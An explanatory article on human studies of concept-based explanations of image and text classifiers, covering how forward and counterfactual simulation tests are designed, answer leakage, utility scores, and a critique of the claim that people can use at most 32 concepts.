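# Human studies of concept-based explanations: how explanation length and interface design affect users' understanding of model behaviour

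## What a concept-based explanation says, and what it means to understand a model

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that a person can name and recognise in the input. If an image classifier labels a photo "bedroom", the explanation might list a bed and a windowpane as evidence for that label and a sofa as evidence against it. Each of these properties is a concept, and the classifier is the explained model. Researchers developed such explanations mainly for neural networks that classify images and have since extended them to text, where a concept might be time pressure in an email.

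Concept-based explanations are meant to describe a model in terms people use. A neural network computes with pixel values and activations, the numbers its internal layers pass to one another, and people don't reason in either. An older method, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) objected in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how much ears matter to the class "cat" has to go through many pictures and judge by eye. Whether concepts serve people better has to be tested, and the answer depends on which form of explanation researchers show and what they count as understanding.

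### The main forms

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) classifies concept-based methods by whether the model uses the concepts in its own computation or people use them to analyse a finished model ("post-hoc" explanation), and by whether people specified the concepts or an algorithm found them.

The simplest post-hoc explanation is a weighted sum of concepts. Researchers run a trained model on a probe dataset, a set of inputs that annotators have labelled with concepts, and then fit a logistic regression to predict the model's outputs from the concept labels alone. Each concept receives a coefficient, which is positive if the concept's presence is associated with the class and negative if it is associated with other classes. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based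 Explanations* to explain a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, adding a penalty that favours explanations with fewer concepts. The coefficients measure correlations, and a different probe dataset can produce a very different explanation of the same model.

Their published explanation of "bedroom" has 37 concepts. Four of them are bed (+4.2), sofa (−1.3), windowpane (+0.8) and chair (−0.8). Leaving aside the intercept, a constant that belongs to each class, a photo that contains these four and none of the other 33 scores

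4.2 − 1.3 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.9.

A user who overlooks the bed, perhaps because only a corner of it is in the frame, computes

−1.3 + 0.8 − 0.8 = −1.3.

The photo, the model and the explanation are the same in both lines, and only what the user sees in the photo differs. How well an explanation works therefore depends partly on the user's perception. Seeing a concept that isn't there also changes the score. Coffee-table has a coefficient of −1.5, so a user who mistakes a bedside table for a coffee table gets a score of 1.4 instead of 2.9.

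The user is meant to pick the class with the highest score, so whether such a slip leads to a wrong prediction depends on the other classes' scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues taught participants this rule with a photo that contains a building, sky, a person and a road. The photo scores 3.78 for "golf course", including a constant of 3.71, and 5.83 for "street", so "street" is the better guess. A bedroom score of −1.3 does no harm if every other class scores lower, but it leads to a wrong prediction if a class that was close behind, such as "living room", now scores higher. Overlooking the bed may also change the living room score.

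Kim and colleagues proposed a form that looks inside the model, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photos of striped things, and a set of random photos. The network processes both sets, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, v, is the direction of "striped" in the model's internal space. For a photo x of a zebra, the sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative

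S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.8 would mean that a small push in the striped direction raises the zebra score in 80% of the photos, by however little. Since even a random set of images yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The result is useful for checking a suspicion about a class. It contains no sum that a person could work out for a new photo, which makes it an awkward basis for predicting single outputs.

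TCAV also requires someone to think of the right concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with an algorithm called ACE. It cuts the photos of one class into segments at three levels of resolution, runs each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, discards the outliers and computes a TCAV score for each group. For the class "police van", ACE identified the tyre and the police logo as important, but not the asphalt.

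ACE produces an unnamed collection of image fragments. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept-based explanations, accordingly treats concept space, concept importance and concept interpretation as separate components.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each group of ACE's fragments in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters when someone has to decide whether a new photo contains the concept.

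Many discovery methods compress the model's activations into a few concepts and then rebuild the activations from those concepts. Kůr and colleagues point out that the contributions the user sees then belong to the rebuilt model, whose output may differ from the original model's. They prove that this difference is no larger than the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant that measures how steeply the model's final layers respond to change. The degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes is called its faithfulness.

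A concept bottleneck model (CBM) answers the problem of faithfulness by construction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

y = f(g(x)),

where g detects the concepts in the input x and f computes the answer y from the detected concepts alone. They built one CBM that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The price in accuracy was small: the best of their bird CBMs misclassified 19.9% of photos against 17.5% for a standard network, and on x-rays the best CBMs did slightly better than the standard one. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate how such a model fails. The detector g misses the striped chest of a sparrow, f receives the wrong list,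 and the model names the wrong species. A user who sees the list can spot the omission and, in some interfaces, correct it.

In a CBM with a linear f, the weighted sum is the second half of the model itself, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues had to fit one from outside the model. The first half, which predicts the concepts from the input, is still opaque. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced the concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it, so a model may predict "striped chest" for reasons unrelated to the chest. The display can also leave out information that f uses. In some of the variants that Koh and colleagues trained, f receives a graded score for each concept, but a user may see only "present" or "absent".

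Some methods combine these families. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines post-hoc CBMs, which use TCAV-style concept directions to add a bottleneck to an already trained network.

### One decision or a whole class

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers a whole class or model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that the choice depends on the purpose: a rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for that rejection, while someone looking for bias needs the general pattern. TCAV and ACE give global explanations, while the list of concepts that a CBM detects in one email is a local explanation. A weighted sum can be either. The coefficients for "bedroom" are the same for every photo, so they explain the class, and combining them with the concepts present in one photo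 explains the decision about that photo.

Global knowledge of a model can still help users with single cases. ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball as evidence for "basketball", and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images of the class they checked. They then pasted fragments of important concepts at random onto blank images, and jerseys seemed to be enough for the classifier to predict "basketball". A user who knows this can foresee a mistake on a photo of a team eating dinner in their jerseys.

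### Four senses of "understanding"

Suppose the model being explained labels a photo of a furniture shop "bedroom" because there is a bed in it. Researchers can ask a participant four different questions about this photo, and they call success at any of them "understanding".

| Sense of "understanding" | Question to the participant | Standard for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Which label will the model give? | The model's label, "bedroom" |
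| Finding a fault | Is the model's label right? | The truth: it is wrong |
| Deciding better with the model's help | What kind of place is this? | The truth, "shop", and the accuracy of people without the explanation |
| Feeling that one understands | How well do you understand the model's reasoning? | None, since the answer is a rating |

Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant works out how changing the input would change the output, for instance what would have to be removed from a photo for the model to stop answering "bedroom".

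In forward simulation on familiar tasks, participants can often predict a good model's output by naming what they see and ignoring the explanation, because the model usually gives the true label. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition helps. People who beat chance over its 20 test trials must therefore have learned something about the decision rule. The paper treats the ability to predict the model's output as a minimal requirement for an explanation, and warns that it does not necessarily lead to better joint performance by a person and a model.

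Finding a model's errors requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model. *Why not both?* (2023) tested model simulation and error detection separately, using nine multiple-choice questions at the end of the study. Error detection closely resembled the study's main task, because participants had to inspect a case and judge whether the model's prediction was correct. An experienced birdwatcher could do this for pictures of sparrows without understanding how the model works.

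For the third sense, the comparison group matters most. Bogani and colleagues measured how often people classified emails and sparrows correctly with different amounts of support, including a label-only condition, in which participants saw the model's answer without any explanation. Without that group, readers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the explanation or from copying the answers of a fairly accurate model. Copying can also lead to over-reliance, which means following the model's answer when it is wrong, and even a person who can predict the model perfectly can do this.

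Researchers measure the feeling of understanding with questionnaires. *I-CEE* (2023), which presents a method for selecting explanations to suit the user's expertise, measured both this feeling and users' ability to predict the model's choices. Participants answered 15 questions about which bird species the model might choose, and rated statements such as whether the explanations were useful and helped them understand the machine's reasoning.

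How well people understand a model and how well they feel they understand it should be measured separately. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) expects the two to diverge, because people have misconceptions and do not know what they have missed. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) connects the gap to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of laypeople to overrate their grasp of complex systems. It also reports a case in which explanations that exposed the model's workings improved people's objective understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood. More troublingly, explanations that seem easy can mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants best grasped the stated content of the explanations they found easy, but they also drew more wrong conclusions from them about things the explanations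 left unspecified. None of these explanations was a concept list, so the result is a reason for caution about concept-based explanations but isn't direct evidence about them.

### Levels of evaluation and basic designs

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit more laypeople and control the difficulty. Predicting the scene label of a photo from a list of concepts is a task of this kind. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of concepts or the error bounds of Kůr and colleagues. Doshi-Velez and Kim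 consider it most appropriate when human experiments have already validated the kind of model in question. The bedroom example shows why this validation matters, since a sum can reproduce the model's output exactly and still not help a user who overlooks the bed.

Human experiments compare conditions, which are versions of a task that differ in what the researchers want to test. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, and the researchers compare groups of people. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, and the researchers compare each person's answers across conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a between-subjects design, so nobody who worked with 8 concepts also worked with 32, the upper limit they recommend.

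Many studies combine between-subjects and within-subjects comparisons. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one level of support, which allowed them to compare the levels between groups. Random assignment keeps the better birdwatchers, for example, from being concentrated in one group. Everyone then classified ten items, of which the model had eight right and two wrong, so the researchers could also compare how the same people did with good and bad advice. The two studies produced 6,959 classifications from 705 people. Because one person's answers tend to resemble one another, Bogani and colleagues used mixed-effects regression, which allows for differences between people and between items instead of treating every answer as independent.

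## Tasks that test whether people can predict the model

In a prediction task, participants study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output on new inputs. *ConSim* splits the task into three phases. In the initial phase, participants learn what the task is and may receive an explanation of the model as a whole. In the learning phase, they see inputs with the model's predictions and, in some conditions, explanations of those predictions. In the evaluation phase, they see new inputs without the model's predictions and predict the label the model will give.

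A participant's score is the share of their answers that match the model's output. It needs a baseline because a participant who matches the model 80% of the time may have learned from the explanations or from the examples alone, or may just be good at the model's own task. Researchers have therefore compared participants' scores with those of people who studied the same examples without explanations, with the participants' own earlier scores, and with chance.

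Suppose a model labels an email "urgent" if the weights of the concepts in it add up to more than 1. Time pressure has a weight of 2, and a request for a document has a weight of 0.5. In a forward simulation test, participants study these weights and a dozen emails with the model's labels, then predict the model's label for a new email: "Last chance! Our shoe sale ends at noon." Someone who has grasped the rule predicts "urgent", because time pressure alone contributes 2, while someone who relies on common sense wrongly predicts "not urgent".

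In a counterfactual simulation test, participants see an email, the model's answer and the explanation, then predict the model's answer for an edited version of the email. For example, "Please send the signed form by noon" scores 2.5, so the model labels it "urgent". The edited email, "Please send the signed form whenever suits you", has no time pressure and scores 0.5, so the correct prediction is "not urgent". Participants can still see the explanation of the original email while they answer, whereas in the forward test they must apply what they learned earlier to an unrelated email.

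### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can make the forward test trivial by revealing the answer, a problem called answer leakage. If participants saw the total of 2.5 beside the email whose label they had to predict, they could answer correctly without understanding why time pressure matters. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a heatmap encodes only the predicted class, so people would get perfect scores while learning nothing about the classifier. Leakage affects local explanations most. A list of weights for a whole class can stay on screen during the test because participants still have to find the concepts in the new input.

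Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used different items for explanation and testing, noting that three earlier studies had used the same items for both. In their forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same test inputs again. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, and participants saw explanations of the original inputs only in the second. Both tests estimated the effect of the explanations from the change in accuracy between rounds.

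Hase and Bansal also prevented participants from succeeding by simply giving the true answer, by selecting items so that the model was right on only half of them. A person who labels every item correctly and ignores the explanations then scores 50%, which is chance with two labels. However, participants see far more model errors in the experiment than they would in ordinary use, so their scores don't measure how often they would predict the model correctly in practice.

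The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested five types of explanation:

- LIME lists a few features of the input with weights that approximately add up to the model's output, which makes it the closest of the five to a weighted sum of concepts.
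- Anchor gives a rule under which the model's prediction very probably stays the same.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case and the features that matter to the similarity.
- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- The composite combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each dataset column combines both kinds of test, and each test column combines both datasets.

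| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant, and both are uncertain, with 95% margins of ±8.8 points for LIME and ±8.6 for prototypes. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result even if none of the explanations helped. The margins are just as wide elsewhere in the table, so the study doesn't show that the other explanations are useless. Participants also rated the explanations, but higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions.

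Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to predict. People can therefore score low in a forward test because they forgot the explanations. A good score in a counterfactual test doesn't show that they could predict the model's behaviour without the explanations in front of them.

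An explanation can also fail because it doesn't cover the edited input, as one of the counterfactual items shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the model's answer changed to negative. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so participants had no basis for predicting what would happen without it. A list of the concepts in an input has the same gap unless it also shows how much each one affects the model's answer.

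### Measuring the gain in accuracy

Colin and colleagues objected that everyone in Hase and Bansal's experiment predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have raised the second score. They also objected to showing the true labels during learning, which could bias participants. In their own experiments, they left out the true labels and assigned each person to a single condition.

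They collected data from 1,150 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the data from about 240 people for each of three image classifiers. The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two plant families by their leaves, which laypeople can't do unaided. The third often confused two kinds of fox. Each participant completed three sessions of 5 training images and 7 test images. During training, they saw the model's prediction and, in the explanation conditions, a heatmap of the pixels that influenced it. They never saw a heatmap for a test image, but they could look back at that session's training examples, which reduced how much they had to remember.

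The score compares people's accuracy with and without explanations:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x)).

Here f(x) is the model's output on a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without them. P is the probability, over the test images, that a person's prediction matches the model's output. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with them.

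Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, did best on huskies and wolves. After the first session, participants with Grad-CAM matched the model on 77.6% of test images, compared with 55.7% for participants without explanations, so

Utility-5 = 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39.

The ratio is 85.7 / 66.2 = 1.29 in the second session and 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34 in the third. The average of the three sessions is 1.34, which equals the overall utility that Colin and colleagues report. They define overall utility as the area under the Utility-K curve.

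Because utility is a ratio, its maximum depends on how well people do without explanations. Their accuracy without explanations averaged 61.6% for huskies and wolves, so perfect predictions would give a utility of 100 / 61.6 = 1.62. For leaves, it was 75.2%, so the maximum is 1.33. The same utility score on the two tasks therefore doesn't mean the same gain in accuracy, and readers also need the underlying percentages.

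The best method also varied with the task. A plain saliency map was among the least useful explanations for huskies and wolves, at 1.06, but shared the highest score for leaves, at 1.13. Colin and colleagues suspect it suits fine details such as leaf veins better than a broad patch of snow. For foxes, none of the six heatmap methods raised accuracy above the baseline.

Another group received a heatmap of what tends to catch the eye in a photo, computed without the model. This control checks whether people do better merely because a heatmap makes them pay more attention. The group scored 0.95 for huskies and wolves, 1.02 for leaves and 0.94 for foxes, so extra attention doesn't account for the gains.

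Standard faithfulness metrics, which measure how the model's score changes when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which heatmaps would help people. Colin and colleagues offered a different reason for the failure with foxes. A heatmap can show that the ears mattered, but not whether their shape or their width did. If two classes differ in such details, knowing where the model looked is of little use, and people need to know what it found there, which concepts are meant to show.

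### Discovered concepts in the same test

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tested discovered concepts in the same way. Their method, also called CRAFT, cuts crops from images that the model assigns to one class and factorises the network's activations on those crops into a small set of concepts. To estimate each concept's importance, it varies how strongly the concepts are present and measures how much of the variation in the model's output depends on each one. The full version shows users typical crops for each concept and heatmaps of where the concepts occur in a single photo. One group of participants saw this version, a second saw only the crops, and a third saw concepts from ACE, the older discovery method.

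| Utility | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method in Colin and colleagues | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky and wolf result is the strongest evidence here that concepts can help people predict a model. With the full version of CRAFT, participants matched the model on 94.5% of test images on average, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% without explanations. However, the classifier relied on the background, so its rule was easy to express in concepts. Once people notice that snow counts as evidence for one class, they can predict most of the outputs. For leaves, CRAFT's advantage over the best heatmaps was only about one percentage point.

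The fox result counts against Colin and colleagues' account of why heatmaps failed. CRAFT shows people what the model found as well as where, but participants who used it correctly predicted the fox classifier's output on only 52% of images, compared with 60% for people without explanations. With ACE, the figure was 47%. The concepts may have been too coarse to separate two similar animals, or the model's errors may have followed no rule that a person could pick up from 15 examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

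The comparison with the baseline is also weaker than it looks. Fel and colleagues' accuracies for the baseline and the heatmaps are identical to those in the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to CRAFT or the baseline. The two studies also had slightly different entry requirements. Each new condition had only 22 to 32 people, and the group sizes for huskies and wolves add up to 76, not the 84 given in the text. These differences could explain a gap of one percentage point, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points on their own.

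Fel and colleagues separately tested whether their concepts make sense to people. They showed 73 volunteers five image crops, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, where guessing would give 20%. Splitting the concepts into finer ones raised these figures to 75% and 67%, although only the laypeople's gain was statistically significant. People can do this task without knowing anything about the model's decisions, since they only have to see which crops belong together. Concepts can therefore pass this test and still be useless for predicting the model, as happened with the foxes.

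### Judging a prediction and picking the model's output

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested explanations in a setting closer to decision support, where a person sees a prediction and must decide whether to accept it. They ran 19 experiments with 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, which adds up the evidence in a heatmap for each class, and two models that compare parts of a photo with prototypes, which are image patches from the training set. The tasks suit any form of explanation, although none of these methods lists named concepts as evidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues later built their study of 8, 16 and 32 concepts on the same framework.

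In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The photos showed birds, which most people can't identify by species. With Grad-CAM, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Across all four methods, they accepted between 54% and 67% of the incorrect predictions for birds. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But the experiments had no group without explanations, so they can't show how much of the acceptance came from the explanations and how much from a general tendency to agree.

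In the distinction task, participants saw four candidate predictions for one photo, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. In the output-prediction task, they picked the one they thought the model had chosen. Only the Grad-CAM and BagNet groups did this second task. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy in both tasks. The experimenters hid the class names because otherwise someone who recognised the animal or object could pick the right name and ignore the explanations. Without names or explanations, participants would have no basis for choosing, so Kim, Meister and colleagues compared the results with chance rather than with a label-only condition.

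When the model is right, the two tasks have the same correct answer, and participants shown Grad-CAM explanations for birds scored similarly on both, identifying the correct species 71.2% of the time and the model's output 69.2% of the time. When the model was wrong, they identified its output 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, which is about chance. A study that measures only how well people predict a model therefore can't establish that the explanations help people catch errors.

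The BagNet result shows that people can fail to read the answer even when an explanation contains it. The model always chooses the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants who saw all four heatmaps only needed to pick the most strongly coloured one. They succeeded on 50.4% of the birds that the model classified correctly and on 30.0% of those it got wrong. Picking the output from a set of visible explanations tests whether people can read the display, rather than whether they have learned a rule that they could apply to a new photo without explanations.

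The results for prototypes are open to dispute. After pilot studies, Kim, Meister and colleagues left out most of the technical details, such as similarity scores and weights, and had participants work through only the last two steps of one model's decision tree because the full tree was overwhelming. When the model was right, participants found the correct species 54.5% of the time with one prototype model and 33.8% with the other. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding these values and sorting the prototypes by class creates a process very different from the one many such models follow. Colin and colleagues add that simplifying some explanations makes comparisons between methods unfair, since users have to cope with an explanation's complexity. The scores therefore apply to the simplified displays, and participants might have done better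 or worse with the full ones. Regardless of how much the display left out, people's ratings of how similar a photo was to a prototype had almost no correlation (0.06) with the tree model's own similarity scores. An explanation of the form "this part looks like that one" is hard to use if the person doesn't see the resemblance.

### Human tests with concepts since 2025

Much recent work on simulation replaces human participants with a language model. *ConSim* does this for concept-based explanations, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) does it for explanations in words. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can predict the model's behaviour without using the explanations. Experiments with people have also continued.

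*VisionLogic* (2025), which presents a method for finding the visual concepts behind a classifier's decisions, uses a forward test much like that of Colin and colleagues. Participants study images with explanations and the model's predictions, then predict the model's output from new images alone, which avoids answer leakage. They can look back at the training examples, so they do not have to remember every one. A control group never sees an explanation. The instructions also tell participants to focus on the AI's behaviour rather than on what they think is correct, though this is a weaker safeguard than a balanced set of items.

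The design in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) is more vulnerable. Participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets, beer reviews and news articles, without any explanation. They then received an explanation and used it to predict the model's output. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, so participants could read the likely answer off the contributions. The models were also 80% to 90% accurate on these texts. A person who classified all 20 correctly would already match the model on 16 to 18 of them, leaving only two to four texts per dataset on which the explanation could improve the score. Participants could improve on those texts by reading the contributions, without understanding how the model uses the concepts.

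Two human studies from 2026 used explanations that were not concept-based. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared people's predictions before and after they saw a language model's own account of its answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used heatmaps on time-series plots and varied their accuracy. Each participant saw heatmaps that overlapped with the part of the plot that actually determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and learned the model's answer after every training prediction. Researchers could do the same with concepts by replacing some of the true concepts in a list with irrelevant ones. If people predicted the model equally well from the corrupted list, the explanation's content could not be what had helped them.

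## How many concepts people can use

Concept-based methods often use far more concepts than people would want to read. In a paper at the 2023 computer-vision conference CVPR, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite two methods that use all 1,197 concepts in a popular probe dataset, one that uses 660, and Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model for birds, which uses 112. To find out how many concepts people can handle, they asked 125 people to predict the output of a scene classifier. Some participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and others saw only example photos. The paper also shows that explanations often rely on concepts that are harder for a model to learn than the class they explain.

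The paper's abstract gives 32 concepts as an upper bound, and later researchers have used that number as a design rule. Shorter explanations did better on some measures, but the results don't show that people are unable to cope with more than 32 concepts.

### A checklist with live scores

For each photo, participants chose the class they thought the model had predicted, from only four of its 365 classes. Letters replaced the class names, which Kim, Meister and colleagues had also hidden. Next to the photo was a checklist of concepts and, for each of the four classes, a list of coefficients with a total score. Participants ticked every concept they could see, and the four scores changed with each tick, so they could answer by picking the highest score without doing any sums.

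The practice example shows how much a single tick can matter. Its photo contains a wall, a floor and a person, but only the wall and the person have ticks on the practice screen. The second row of the table adds the floor, using the coefficients from that screen.

| Concepts ticked | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, person | 4.81 | 2.85 | **6.46** | −0.43 |
| Wall, person, floor | **6.44** | 2.85 | 4.22 | −2.09 |

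The floor adds 1.63 to Scene 1 and subtracts 2.24 from Scene 3, so a participant who overlooks it will choose Scene 3 instead of Scene 1, even if they follow the rule perfectly.

The number of concepts in each condition is the length of the whole checklist, which the four classes share. The score for a single class can depend on far fewer. For example, the practice checklist had 11 concepts, but the score for Scene 2 depended on only two. With 32 concepts, participants therefore had 32 things to look for in the photo, but the score for each class did not necessarily have 32 terms.

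Ramaswamy and colleagues made five sets of ten photos. Half of each set showed homes or hotels, and the other half shops, markets, cities and other commercial scenes. They used only photos for which the explanation and the model gave the same answer, so anyone who ticked exactly the right concepts would see the model's answer ranked first.

The groups with 8 concepts, 16 concepts and example photos had 25 people each, and each person saw ten photos. The 32-concept group had 50 people, who saw five photos each because ten made the study "too long and overwhelming". Each group therefore made 250 predictions. People in the example group saw no concepts. For each of the four classes, they saw ten photos that the model had assigned to it, and they looked for the class that best matched the new photo.

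The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. On a five-point scale, they rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 on average, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics.

### Recall, time and accuracy

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
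| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Photos per participant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Recall of concepts | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Prediction accuracy | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Recall is the share of the concepts in a photo that participants ticked. It doesn't count ticks for concepts that aren't in the photo, although these also change the scores.

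Dividing the median time by the number of concepts gives 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts, 1.7 with 16 and 1.4 with 32. It would be easy to conclude that people rushed through the longer lists, but part of the time on each photo went into looking at it and choosing a class, however long the list was. The formula

time per photo = 7.8 s + 1.2 s × number of concepts

gives 17.4, 27.0 and 46.2 seconds, close to the three medians. Three medians can't establish such a formula, but they are consistent with people spending about the same time on every extra concept.

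Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated prediction accuracy in the three concept groups from participants' ticks, although participants also chose a class for each photo. They worked out which class had the highest score given each person's ticks and counted the prediction as correct if that class was the model's output. The published accuracy therefore measures people's perception, with a computer doing all the reasoning. Perfect ticks would have given 100% on these photos, so the missing 35 to 37 percentage points come entirely from ticking errors. The figure doesn't measure whether people understood the scores or trusted them enough to choose the highest.

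### Testing the limit of 32

Of the performance measures, recall gives the strongest support for short explanations. It fell by 14.9 points between 8 and 32 concepts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 points if the published standard deviations describe differences between participants. Most of the fall (10.7 points) came between 8 and 16 concepts, and only 4.2 points came between 16 and 32, so there was no sudden drop near 32. On recall alone, the data would support using 8 concepts.

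The length of the list may not be the only cause of the fall in recall. One of the 32-concept screens included ashcan, pedestal, bucket and trade name, which are harder to spot than a wall or the sky. If longer lists contain more concepts of this kind, average recall will fall even if people look for each concept just as carefully. Comparing how well the three groups recognised the same eight concepts would separate the two explanations. Fatigue may also have contributed to the gap between 8 and 16 concepts, because each person made 80 decisions in the 8-concept group and 160 in the 16-concept group. It is less likely to explain the gap between 16 and 32, since people in the 32-concept group also made 160 decisions each, on half as many photos.

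Participants missed a larger share of the concepts on longer lists, but the right class still had the highest score about as often, so accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is that many of the extra concepts have little weight. In the 37-concept explanation of "bedroom", the absolute values of the eight largest coefficients add up to 11.9, and those of the other 29 add up to 11.3. Overlooking the bed changes the score by 4.2, while overlooking one of those 29 changes it by 0.4 on average, but both mistakes count equally in recall.

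Accuracy may not be flat. The difference between 8 and 32 concepts is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +12, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss or gain of several points from the longer list.

A more serious problem is the choice of photos, which removed the main advantage of a longer explanation. As Ramaswamy and colleagues told participants later in the study, explanations with more concepts agree with the model more often. But everyone predicted the model only on photos where the explanation did agree with it. Suppose that 8-concept explanations agree with the model on 60% of all photos and 32-concept explanations on 80%. Suppose also that participants' ticks lead to the model's output on 10% of the photos where the explanation is wrong. With the accuracies from the study, the results over all photos would be

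8 concepts: 0.6 × 64.8% + 0.4 × 10% = 42.9%,

32 concepts: 0.8 × 63.6% + 0.2 × 10% = 52.9%.

The 60%, 80% and 10% figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is not. If people's accuracy stays the same as explanations get longer on photos where the explanation is right, and longer explanations are right more often, people may well predict the model better with 32 concepts than with 8.

The study also has no performance data for more than 32 concepts, because no participant ticked concepts from a list of 64. The claim that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts therefore depends on participants' stated preferences, not on recall, time or accuracy.

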